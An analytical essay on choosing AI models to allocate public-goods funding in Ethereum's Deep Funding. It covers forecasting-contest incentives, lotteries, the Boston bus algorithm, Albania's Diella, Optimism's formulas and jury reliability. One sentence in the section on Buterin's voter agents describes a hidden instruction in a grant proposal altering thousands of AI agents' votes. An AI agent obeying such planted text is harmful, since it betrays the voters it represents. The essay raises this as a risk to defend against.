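The gap has since narrowed to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in a season with 274 bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. So a contest can now attract models that forecast world events about as well as the best people do.

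It is much less good at finding the single best model. These are some of the leading bots from the spring season, as Metaculus ranked them:

| Rank | Bot | Total score | Average score | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 5,442 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 5,293 | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 4,993 | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 4,162 | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
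| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 3,750 | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

Even the intervals for first and tenth place overlap, and Metaculus concluded that none of the top ten clearly differed from the others. If the first two bots' scores varied independently, showing that a gap as small as theirs was real would take about 25,000 questions. The number may be lower because both bots answered mostly the same questions, but it is probably still far more than any jury will judge. Larger differences are easy to detect. Metaculus ran eight pairs of its own bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the version that reasoned more won every time.

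A fund could combine several of the best models instead of relying on the winner. Against the professionals, the top spring bot scored −4.51 by itself, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse, and in the summer season a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A contest can therefore be useful for drawing up a shortlist even when it can't rank the models on it. The trial run gave the decision to one winner, which is a more fragile way to use a ranking.

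### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

The argument for honesty under a proper scoring rule assumes that entrants care about their expected score. If only the winner gets a prize, they care instead about their chance of having the best score, and honesty may not maximise that.

Suppose eleven builders all think there is a 60 percent chance that the jury will prefer project A, and ten of them report 0.6. If the eleventh also reports 0.6, everyone ties and she wins about one time in eleven. If she reports 1.0, she has the best score whenever the jury prefers A, so she wins six times in ten. Her expected penalty under the squared rule rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but that doesn't matter if she cares only about winning. Reporting 0.61 would work just as well while her rivals stay at 0.6, but once they start raising their numbers too, she has a reason to go higher.

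The best forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with an even chance of happening. Alice correctly forecasts 0.5, Bob forecasts 0.9 and Charlie forecasts 0.1. Alice loses either way, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

Deep Funding asks for weights rather than probabilities, but it has the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If three entrants all say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them moves to just below 0.5, that entrant wins whenever the quantity is lower than the new answer, which is nearly half the time.

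In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled two forecasters predicting one event. Each is paid under a proper scoring rule, plus a bonus for beating the other, and they typically exaggerate their forecasts when the bonus matters. Forecasters also do this in real contests. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, ran one in 2017 on the results of a college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

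Exaggeration can sometimes help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. Forecasters who want to stand out rely more on what only they know, which a simple average of honest forecasts underweights. A fund that adopts one winner's weights misses this benefit because it takes on that winner's exaggeration without averaging across forecasters.

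With enough questions, a reckless guesser will eventually fall behind. But *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to be too cautious, however many questions there are. Suppose she knows the likelier answer to each of 32 questions and is right to give it 90 percent, while her rivals know nothing and report 50 percent. If she reports 90 percent, she beats them when at least 23 of the likelier answers come true. If she reports 70 percent, she needs only 20. She gives up some of her expected score to protect her lead.

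The right person still wins in this example. Even with honest reports she would lose less than once in a thousand contests. But if a fund pays out according to her submitted numbers, it will treat strong and weak projects more alike than she thinks it should. Monroe and colleagues also find a more favourable case, in which two contestants stay roughly honest because each is unsure how good the other is and how the events will turn out. Close contests with noisy scores may resemble this case.

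### Lotteries and other repairs

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy in every situation if the same entries and outcomes always produce the same winner. Their solution is a lottery called ELF. For one question and *n* entrants, each entrant's chance of winning is

(1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others),

where scores run from 0 to 1 under a proper rule. An entrant can't change the others' scores, so the only way to improve her chance is to raise her own expected score, and honesty does that. In the example with eleven builders, the one who says 0.6 now wins 9.1 percent of the time. If she says 1.0, her chance falls to 7.6 percent.

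The drawback is that the best entrant often loses. With *n* entries, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect model facing 29 very poor ones wins at most one time in 15. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the questions must be independent, and learning about one must not change an entrant's beliefs about another. Deep Funding's comparisons don't meet that condition, because the same project appears in many of them and the same juror makes several. The score must also have fixed limits, which squared error on the logarithm of a multiple lacks unless the organisers cap the multiples.

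Even where I-ELF does work, it needs far more questions than a contest in which everyone is honest and the highest score wins. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number grows in proportion to *n* log *n* with I-ELF and log *n* in the honest contest, where *n* is the number of entrants. With 30 entrants, their formulas guarantee a 95 percent chance of choosing a forecaster whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best after about 1,300 yes-or-no questions in the honest contest and about 112,000 with I-ELF. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer questions may be enough, but Deep Funding's whole trial run had only about 700 judgments.

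Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise that also picks the winner at random, but with odds that change only gradually as scores change. A small exaggeration can no longer turn a hopeless entry into a certain winner, so entrants report something close to their real beliefs. The number of questions again grows only with log *n*.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, say that to their knowledge no meaningful competition has used either kind of lottery, partly because organisers dislike leaving the winner to chance. A public fund would find it even harder to explain why a random draw had put the second-best model in charge of dividing the money.

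Srinivasan and colleagues' own method, WOMAC, needs no lottery. They blame the problem on noise in the outcomes, and prove that under certain assumptions honesty can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores entries against the truth without this noise. WOMAC tries to approximate that truth by finding the combination of the other entrants' forecasts that best fits the outcomes on the other questions. It then scores each entrant against this combination. Suppose an event with a 5 percent chance happens. An entrant who said 6 percent would score badly under ordinary scoring, but WOMAC might compare her forecast with a combined forecast of 4 percent. On real forecasting data, WOMAC's scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did, though Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that honesty is always the best strategy under it.

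Deep Funding has plenty of noise to remove. duemelin chose weights to fit 374 of the jury's comparisons, and they still missed the jurors' stated multiples by a root-mean-square factor of nearly eight. But WOMAC assumes that entrants' errors are independent given the truth, and AI models share many of their errors. If most entries overrate the same famous project, the combined forecast may too, and a builder who rated it correctly would then lose points for disagreeing.

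A simpler option is to spread the rewards by paying every entrant according to a proper score, which again makes honesty the best policy. Few organisers do this because, as Witkowski and colleagues explain, a single large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay. Metaculus' FutureEval is a partial exception. According to its web page, developers compete for a share of $175,000 a year, and 29 of the 39 who answered a survey after the autumn 2025 tournament had won something. For a grant fund, sharing the prize money is not enough, because a builder who wants to control the grants will still exaggerate if the top entry alone sets the weights.

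### Several entries from one team

Duplicate entries, which the designers of Deep Funding's market cite as a weakness of contests, can greatly raise a team's odds of winning. Suppose 30 equally skilled teams compete and one submits ten versions of its model, making 39 entries in all. If those versions differ from each other as much as the other teams' models do, that team's chance of winning rises from about 3 percent to 26 percent, even though it has learned nothing more about the projects.

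Entries that contradict each other are even more effective. On a single question, a team that enters both 1.0 and 0.0 is certain to beat ten honest rivals who all say 0.6. The trick is weaker over many questions, but a team can still submit two versions that differ only on the comparison most likely to decide the ranking. Lotteries don't stop teams from gaining by submitting multiple entries, because in ELF every entry starts with the same chance and ten identical copies get ten tickets. WOMAC scores an entrant against a combination of the other forecasts, but that combination would include any she submitted under other names.

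Organisers usually limit how many entries each participant can submit. Kaggle's basketball contest allowed two. Two of the top five bots in FutureEval's spring ranking had the Preseen name, so one developer can fill several places on a shortlist meant to provide variety. A fund that combines the best ten models would do better to take only one from each developer.

Write-ups help to show which entries share a method. Gitcoin required them from prize winners in GG23, where builders explained seven of the 11 models. The GG24 operators planned to use them to judge which contest entries were valid. An organiser could also have each team name one final entry before the held-out judgments are used, so that a team can't benefit from whichever of its versions happens to score best on them by luck. All these rules depend on knowing who is behind each account, which is difficult when anyone can enter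 under a pseudonym.

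## The case for leaving the choice to an accountable body

Even a contest with perfect rules can only rank models against a goal that somebody has already chosen. Suppose a fund has to divide money between two projects. Almost every Ethereum program relies on the first, and a company pays the project's staff. Half as many rely on the second, and its only maintainer is about to quit. Jurors who ask which project has been more valuable will probably favour the first, while those who ask where a grant would do more good may favour the second. A model might predict either jury's choices very well, but its score gives no reason to prefer one question to the other. Sceptics say choosing what to ask is the real public decision, and that it belongs to people the public can question and replace.

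### What would count as success?

Gasquez has raised this objection as an entrant in both Deep Funding's contest and its market. He likes the basic idea, which he describes as people shifting from designing funding procedures by hand to specifying what a good allocation looks like, but he complains that nobody has specified it. In image recognition, researchers can count how often a program names the right object. Deep Funding's organisers can measure how closely a model agrees with jurors, but they have no process for checking whether the weights they set were any good. Gasquez wants falsifiable hypotheses. The operators could predict, for instance, that projects paid this way will be better maintained after two years than similar projects paid by a committee.

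He also asks why the fund needs a market if it has enough jury comparisons. Once the comparisons link every project to every other, directly or through a chain, the organisers' formula already gives each project a share, and the fund could pay out those shares.

Connecting 98 projects takes at least 97 comparisons, but with so few, a single careless answer could distort many shares. Gasquez cites theoretical results showing that the number of comparisons needed for accurate scores grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of projects, provided the comparisons are well spread. For the 98 repositories in GG24, that is about 450, ignoring a constant factor that may be large. The operators counted about 500 judgments in that round, although some may have been originality scores. The jury may therefore have been close to being able to divide the money by itself.

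The usual reply is that models extend the jury's judgment to cases it never sees. The 34 core projects in Deep Funding's first call for models had about 150 dependencies each, so by the same rule of thumb the jury would have needed roughly 25,000 comparisons, about 40 times as many as it had made. Gasquez himself says that jurors can't produce accurate weights for hundreds of projects by comparing pairs. Their comparisons also don't help with a project that applies after they have finished.

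So the reply is strong for dependencies and new applicants, as long as the cases the jury judged resemble the ones it didn't, but much weaker for a list of 45 or 98 core projects. The organisers could test it on the core projects by computing weights from the jury's published comparisons alone, then checking whether the best model predicts held-out comparisons better than those weights do. duemelin's entry in the trial contest, which used no outside data, was close to such a baseline. If the models can't beat the baseline, the fund could calculate weights that are at least as good from the jury's comparisons, without paying prizes.

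### The Boston school buses

In 2017 Boston's school district held a contest for an algorithm to plan its buses. It used the winners' work for one purpose but abandoned it for another. The district was spending about $2,000 per student a year on transport, the most in the country, according to Route Fifty (2019). Parents could choose from about ten schools, so one school might draw children from more than 20 zip codes. About 5,000 students with special needs needed door-to-door transport. Ten employees spent thousands of hours drawing the routes by hand.

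The district gave researchers anonymised data and asked for efficient routes and better start times. Traffic Technology Today's *MIT team wins Boston Transportation Challenge* reports that the challenge lasted three months and had a $15,000 prize for the first round. Dimitris Bertsimas and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won. Their algorithm assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes on which nobody rides for more than an hour, and then assigns buses to routes across the whole city. This last step improves on planning each school separately, because using slightly more buses for one school can be cheaper overall if those buses are then in the right place to serve another. In 30 minutes, the algorithm produced routes 20 percent more efficient than the handmade ones.

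That summer the district cut about 50 buses, or 7 to 8 percent of its fleet. A district manager said neither rides nor walks to stops got longer. The district estimated its savings at $3 million to $5 million, although MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* notes that the figure is hard to determine because student numbers and needs were also changing. Schlosser (2017) reported that dozens of drivers would lose their jobs. In 2019 a new superintendent was still worried about late buses, but the district was using the algorithm for a third year, and staff were adjusting the routes by hand.

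The team also helped the district plan new start times. Research suggested that teenagers learn badly when school starts before eight, and the existing timetable gave white students more of the convenient times. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the new plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before eight from 74 to 6 percent and saved another $12 million a year. It would have changed start times at 85 percent of schools, by a median of one hour.

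*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, describes what happened next. Officials had consulted about 10,000 people but hadn't made clear to families how their own days would change. When the district published the timetable in December 2017, some parents found that their child's school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters brought signs reading "Families over algorithms" to a school committee meeting. The superintendent withdrew the plan on 22 December, in a letter that appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* (2017).

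The contest worked well for the routes because, apart from the drivers, hardly anyone objected to carrying the same children on fewer buses. For the start times, it found a team that could calculate the cost of any timetable. But no entry could be right or wrong about how much a teenager's sleep should count against a parent's working hours. Martin told MuckRock that an algorithm "cannot choose your policy" and can only narrow the options to good ones. *AI bus route fail* (2023), a statistics blog post on a later school-bus failure, likewise argues that choosing what to optimise usually matters more than the method.

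Many families had also arranged their lives around the existing timetable and wanted to keep it. Goodman points out that the team could have run the program again with more weight on stability, though the result would have been somewhat less equal. She adds that the district never asked entrants for a tool for families to question a result or seek an exception, so the winners had no reason to build one.

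It is less clear that the accountable body made the right decision. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, who had signed an article criticising the plan, writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that he had second thoughts when the team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, compared with about 15 percent of families in the school system. The officials may have responded to the people who had time to protest. But civil rights groups also opposed the plan, because poorer households are less able to rearrange their days. Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, argued in The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) that the work was still worth doing because it had exposed the disparities.

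Deep Funding's operators hope people will accept its results as they accept election results. But Boston's parents didn't accept the school timetable produced by a contest's winning team, even though the team was very capable.

### How governments choose models now

The US government compares models but lets officials choose. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, opened a shared platform called USAi. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) explains that agencies can try several models there at no up-front cost before they pick one. Someone still has to decide which models the platform includes. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi* reported that it would start with models from four companies, not including xAI's Grok.

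More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and Bordoloi (2026) reports a plan to add 16 more by the end of the year. In March 2026, GSA announced a project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop common tests that agencies would run before using a model in their work.

Under this arrangement the government doesn't need a single goal, because an agency that answers letters and one that reviews contracts can look at the same results and choose different models. But an official can also run all the tests and then buy the model she already wanted. USAi is mainly for tools that help staff with everyday tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about how to choose a model that divides public money.

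In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a "minister" to oversee public tenders. He promised that the tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

Fourteen months later, the government had not yet built the procurement system that Diella is supposed to work in. In September 2026 the economy minister set autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that she had said it would start within the autumn. The government presented its new model on 17 November (Kalemi 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*),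 and Rama said that work on the system was ready to begin. Diella would collect company records from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of tender documents and the evaluation of bids. But the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that people will still make the decisions.

Critics doubt the motives behind Diella's appointment. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. In September 2026, 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relayed a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders. These allegations are a good argument for letting outsiders enter models, since the body that appoints a system may need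 watching too.

Rama's own figures suggest that ordinary reforms can also do a lot. He said the share of tenders negotiated without competition fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent in 2025. If that is right, Albania made most of the improvement before it had an AI minister.

### Letting voters choose the formula

Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, runs a Retro Funding programme that rewards projects for work that has already proved useful. Voters used to judge the projects directly, but *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that the largest rounds turned into popularity contests. As a compromise, voters in the programme's seventh season, in 2025, chose the formula for dividing the money instead.

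*Retro Funding S7*, by Carl Cervone, describes the three options they had for programming tools. Every option used a map of which applications rely on which tools and which developers work on them, and passed credit along the links. Arcturus favoured tools that many projects already used, Bellatrix favoured fast-growing ones, and Canopus gave more weight to developers' activity on GitHub. One setting, the half-life, controlled how quickly old activity loses value. Choosing it is a judgment about what deserves a reward, though it looks like a technical detail. With a half-life of one year, a contribution from two years ago counts a quarter as much as one made today, and with a half-life of six months it counts a sixteenth as much.

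A formula could win with 22 approvals if 44 of the roughly 147 eligible voters took part. Projects were still signing up, so voters saw results simulated on earlier applicants. The same three projects, Ethers.js, OpenZeppelin and wevm, made the top five under every formula, so the top of the list gave voters little help in choosing a formula. One voter complained that the round gave voters very little control, and that projects could easily inflate some of the inputs, such as GitHub stars. A developer who hoped for a grant defended the Bellatrix formula because it would help new projects like the debugger their team had just released.

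Optimism decided that voting on algorithms had "proved too abstract". *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that many voters chose a formula by how well their favourite projects did under it, which brought back many of the problems of voting on projects. Optimism was happier with the formulas themselves, which some recipients found more credible than subjective scores. From the eighth season, Cervone's organisation, Open Source Observer, was to maintain the formulas under the Optimism Foundation's oversight. Voters kept control of the budget and scope, and could refuse to fund the programme if they disliked its results.

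It is reasonable to judge a formula by its results on familiar projects. Deep Funding's organisers do much the same when they score models against jurors' opinions, but their jurors compare projects without first seeing which model would benefit. A juror can still favour a friend's project, but can't as easily pick the model that pays that project the most.

### An agent for each voter

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin proposed personal AI agents for voters in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that manage shared funds and rules through online votes. DAOs face thousands of decisions, and most members have time for few of them. According to *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin proposes AI ‘stewards’ to help reinvent DAO governance* (2026), each member would have a model trained on their past messages and stated values. It would vote on their behalf on routine matters and refer important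 ones back to them. Cryptography would hide how each person voted, which makes bribery harder because a briber couldn't check the vote. Prediction markets would have a smaller role. Agents would bet on which proposals will pass, so that members can ignore the poor ones.

Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity* reports that Buterin warned in the same post against giving AI systems power directly. His plan doesn't require choosing one model or one jury for everybody, because each agent has to predict only its owner, who is the best judge of whether it was right.

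But the owners use agents because they lack time, so many may never check. The agents may also be less varied than their owners. Buterin (2026) complained in a March talk, *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, that the world has at most twenty models "that really are more like three of them". If most agents run on those few models, a hidden instruction in one grant proposal could change thousands of votes, and the secrecy that prevents bribery could make the attack harder for outsiders to spot.

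### Are committees any better?

Supporters of markets answer that human committees are biased, slow and easy to capture. Optimism's earlier funding rounds give them plenty of evidence. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that the 24 voters in the first round couldn't tell how much larger one project's impact was than another's, and that the third round gave voters too much to assess. Taking the median vote, which is harder to manipulate than the average, limited the effect of conflicts of interest. But it also narrowed the differences between awards, so the top 1 percent of projects received only six times the median award.

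But these are mostly failings of large groups of voters, not of a small committee that has to defend its decisions. Albania and Boston are better evidence against accountable bodies. In Albania, an agency under investigation for rigging tenders built the system meant to stop corruption. Boston's officials had wanted to change school start times for decades, but gave up within weeks of a protest.

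Supporters of markets are probably right about speed, since models can reassess thousands of projects once a jury has finished. Their argument about bias and capture is weaker because a competition still needs a committee, like the one that decided which jury judgments counted in GG24. Someone can help a friend's project by choosing sympathetic jurors or a favorable scoring formula, and outsiders may find that harder to notice than an undeserved grant.

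Gasquez suggests letting the funder openly make the final choice. Developers, users and other groups would compete by each publishing a set of weights, and the funder would pick one set and pay its curators a percentage of the money. But a funder that sees the results of every set before choosing can pick the one that favours its friends. It could reduce that risk by committing to a goal and a test before anyone submits weights. Boston's district set its goals first, but many families rejected them only when they saw the timetable.

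## Is the jury a sound yardstick?

A fund needs something to test submitted weights against, even if it fixes the test before anyone submits them. Deep Funding uses its jurors' choices, because nobody can look up what a compiler is worth to Ethereum. In *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, Gasquez (2025) says nobody knows whether elaborate funding mechanisms do better than an expert who spends ten minutes writing down weights. He proposes checking which set of weights best fits the jurors' choices. This works only if those choices are consistent enough to tell one set from another.

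### Turning comparisons into weights

The organisers fit weights to the logarithms of the jurors' multiples. Suppose jurors give conflicting answers, saying that A is worth five times B, B is worth twice C, and A is worth four times C. On the logarithmic scale, A's score should be ln 5 = 1.61 above B's, B's should be ln 2 = 0.69 above C's, and A's should be ln 4 = 1.39 above C's. No three scores meet all these conditions, so the program chooses the scores with the smallest sum of squared errors.

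When jurors have compared every pair once, the calculation is short. Each project's score is the sum of its differences from the others, divided by the number of projects:

- A: (1.61 + 1.39) / 3 = 1.00
- B: (0.69 − 1.61) / 3 = −0.31
- C: (−0.69 − 1.39) / 3 = −0.69

Raising *e* to these powers gives 2.71, 0.74 and 0.50. Dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.69, 0.19 and 0.13. The fitted weights make A worth 3.7 times B rather than five, and 5.4 times C rather than four. Each of the three answers is off by the same factor, 1.36, so we can't tell from the fit which juror was wrong.

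Squaring errors gives extreme answers a lot of influence, and the Huber loss limits it. For a miss of *u*, the Huber penalty is ½*u*² up to some limit *δ*, and *δ*(|*u*| − ½*δ*) beyond it. Because the penalty grows linearly past the limit, an extreme answer affects the result no more than one at the limit. Suppose two jurors say A is worth twice as much as B and a third says 999 times as much. Minimizing squared errors gives A 94 percent of the money, while the Huber loss with a limit of 1 gives it 77 percent.

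The Huber loss can also raise a project's share, by giving less weight to the one juror who disliked it. If two jurors say A is worth ten times B and a third says the reverse, A gets 68 percent with squared errors and 86 percent with the Huber loss. This effect may have helped the archive of Ethereum standards to its 30 percent share in the pilot. A squared-error fit by duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, gave the archive 16.8 percent. On a pot of $350,000, the difference would be about $46,000. But duemelin had only the public judgments, so the formula may not account for the whole difference. In the notes, Gasquez asks for a proper process for deciding who picks the formula and why.

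### How much the trial jurors agreed

Sources give different totals for the trial jury because they count different things.

| Judgments | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 611 from 51 jurors | 402 on core projects and 209 on dependencies, up to 31 March 2025 | *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* |
| About 650 from 45 jurors | The first phase of collection, roughly nine months | *Lessons from Building Verdict* |
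| 700 | Comparisons among the 45 repositories in the trial run | *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* |
| 628 | The comparisons that the operators published | *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* |
| 407 from 37 jurors | The part used for training and the public leaderboard | *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* |

The 611 and the 628 are close by coincidence, since a third of the 611 concern dependencies. One operator said they were holding more judgments in reserve, which probably explains most of the gap between 628 and 700.

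These totals are weak evidence of quality, which is easiest to check where two jurors judged the same pair. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* found 60 such pairs of core projects, and the jurors picked the same project in 63 percent of them. Random choices would agree half the time, and with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 75 percent. Niemerg's figure is similar, with jurors disagreeing about the order 40 percent of the time. Jurors agreed on 89 percent of 28 pairs of dependencies, but many of those choices were easy because the lists mixed vital libraries with minor utilities.

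Disagreement among jurors limits how well any model can score. If a fraction *q* of jurors prefer the favourite in a pair, two jurors agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement rate of 63 percent corresponds to a *q* of about 0.75. A model that knew the majority's choice on every pair would therefore match individual jurors at most about three-quarters of the time, so the contest has to separate models within the range between that and the 50 percent expected from guessing.

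Jurors were worse at saying how much more one project was worth than another. Their median answer was five times, but the weights that best fitted all the answers had a median ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors overstate differences by a factor of about three. They may well do so, but disagreement about which project is worth more could produce nearly all of that gap without any exaggeration. If jurors split 72 to 28 on every pair, two jurors picked at random would disagree 40 percent of the time. If all of them also said "five times", the opposite answers would mostly cancel out and the fitted multiple would be 5 to the power of 0.44, or about two. In that case, teaching jurors to give smaller multiples wouldn't help much, because they would still disagree about the order.

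One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the fit, Solidity had roughly a quarter of the funds. The software never showed jurors how their answers affected the funding, so Niemerg couldn't tell whether the juror intended that result. He also doesn't report what Solidity would have received without that answer. Solidity is a popular project, so the juror may not be the only reason for its share.

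Gasquez tested this influence more systematically by removing one juror at a time from the 407 public judgments and refitting the weights. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, he reports that removing one juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed the weights by 34 percent on average. Removing the next most influential juror changed them by 5 percent. This sensitivity is not surprising, because 252 of the 321 pairs were each judged by only one juror, so no other juror could contradict an odd answer.

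More encouragingly, he found that no juror preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A, although some gave inconsistent multiples. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the median juror made 12 comparisons, and 12 random pairs from 47 repositories will seldom contain a loop where such a contradiction could appear.

Jurors could also agree and be wrong. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, an entrant called i-anasop compared the jury's weights with PageRank, a formula that scores a project higher when other important projects rely on it, and found almost no correlation (−0.13). Jurors put client programs and specifications at the top, but ranked blst, a cryptography library that 26 of the other projects use, in the middle. Clients are programs that people run rather than build on, so the jury may be right and PageRank wrong, but a model's score can't settle which is.

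### What changed with Verdict

Anyone can log in to Verdict, Niemerg's new jury software, with an ENS name (a readable label for an Ethereum account). A juror picks the three projects she considers most valuable, gets seven more at random, and can swap any of those seven for another random one. She then makes ten comparisons and gives three originality scores. She can skip any question she doesn't feel able to answer.

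Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation both reposted the launch announcement. About 50 people logged in, and about 20 finished. The operators counted roughly 200 comparisons of core projects, 50 originality scores and 240 judgments on dependencies, which fits that turnout. The 200 comparisons had to cover 98 repositories, so each repository appeared in about four on average, compared with about 28 in the trial run's published data. Gasquez's rule of thumb suggests 450 comparisons for 98 projects, more than twice as many. Despite nearly 500 judgments in total, the GG24 jury was at that stage far from able to divide the money by itself.

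Niemerg blames motivation more than the software. The operators estimate that each question takes 2 to 20 minutes, so 13 questions could take from about half an hour to over four hours. Jurors got only recognition in return. Most of the data came from people whom Devansh Mehta, the programme's leader, had messaged personally. Almost all the judgments on dependencies came from sessions in which he sat with a maintainer or talked them through the questions on a call.

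The software also had problems. Logging in could take ten seconds. Some jurors felt they had to know all 98 projects before picking three, and others disliked being given projects they hadn't chosen. Niemerg dropped a question about the least valuable project because jurors found it uncomfortable and would have had to read the whole list to answer it.

Users liked the AI-written summaries best. Several jurors read them and answered questions they might otherwise have skipped. AI did much more of the work on dependencies. A language model searched each project's code to see how it used each dependency, then compared random pairs of dependencies, arguing for each side before choosing. Niemerg used the Huber loss to turn those choices into the suggested weights that maintainers see. Several maintainers said the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case.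 They typically changed four to seven entries in a list of about 70.

### Can jurors check an AI whose answer they have seen?

Alongside each comparison of core projects, Verdict shows an AI's suggested winner, a multiple and a short explanation. Niemerg meant this as a reference point for jurors who didn't know what a reasonable multiple looked like. But the suggestion and the summaries both draw on the same set of weights, made by Gasquez. The model that wrote each summary was given the project's rank in those weights and four examples of how strongly to describe projects at different ranks. For the suggestions, Niemerg turned the weights into an answer for each pair and told the model to disagree with it less than 10 percent of the time.

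A juror who finds that two summaries support the suggestion may think she has confirmed it, when she has seen the same opinion twice. Gasquez also entered the GG24 contest, which is scored using the jury's judgments. Niemerg invited other builders to supply models for the suggestions, but none had done so when he wrote.

*The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025), an essay whose author helped develop the method behind the trial's voting software, defends showing jurors AI summaries and statistics. It argues that jurors weigh the same information differently, and that applicants find a varied group of people harder to game than a fixed formula. This is a good defence of factual summaries. A juror who learns that a program accounts for 41 percent of Ethereum's execution clients can still decide how much that matters, but a suggested answer makes that decision for her.

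Even moderate deference could change which model wins. Suppose a juror privately thinks that A is worth four times as much as B, the AI suggests that they are equal, and she settles on twice as much, which is halfway between on a logarithmic scale. A model that predicted her private opinion perfectly is now off by a factor of two, and so is a model that copied the AI's suggestion. If she moves any further towards the suggestion, the copying model wins. Less deference is enough if the better model is imperfect. For example, if its errors are half as large as the AI's and unrelated to them, the two models tie when jurors move three-eighths of the way towards the suggestion.

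Niemerg doesn't report how often jurors followed the suggestions, so we can't tell whether GG24 was near that point. Higher agreement among jurors wouldn't settle it either, because jurors who all lean towards the same suggestion will agree more. The jury will then look more reliable, even though part of its random error has become a shared bias. A market can average away random error, but its traders have no reason to correct a bias the jurors share.

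Verdict could measure the suggestion's effect by hiding it from a random half of jurors, or by recording each juror's answer before showing the suggestion. AI may also have influenced jurors in the pilot, before Verdict. *The Pairwise Paradigm* describes AI summaries in the pilot's software, but Niemerg lists them among his additions.

The problem is more serious for dependencies. If a maintainer corrects seven of 70 entries, the other 63 are still the AI's. The maintainer may have checked and approved them, or may have stopped reading. The same AI weights also set the market's opening prices, so a trader who didn't move those prices would look well informed on every entry the maintainer hadn't changed. Maintainers can't easily start from a blank table, since they couldn't cope with long lists before, but the software could leave a few random entries empty and compare the maintainers' answers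 with the AI's.

### The committee over the jury

Because the jury was opened to anyone with an ENS name, a committee of three has to filter the judgments. Its members are Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Mehta, and two of them can vote to add another. The committee accepts only judgments with strong written reasons. In principle, it could change the outcome without changing any weights by being stricter about reasons it disagrees with.

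Its members also have ties to projects in the round. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild, and some of the guild's repositories were in the trial run and carried over to GG24. The operators also added their own repository to the list. There is no evidence that any member has favoured these projects. The operators describe the committee as a stopgap, acknowledge that it "holds significant power", and have asked for advice on its design. They list the share of judgments accepted as a measure of success, but did not give the figure in their status report.

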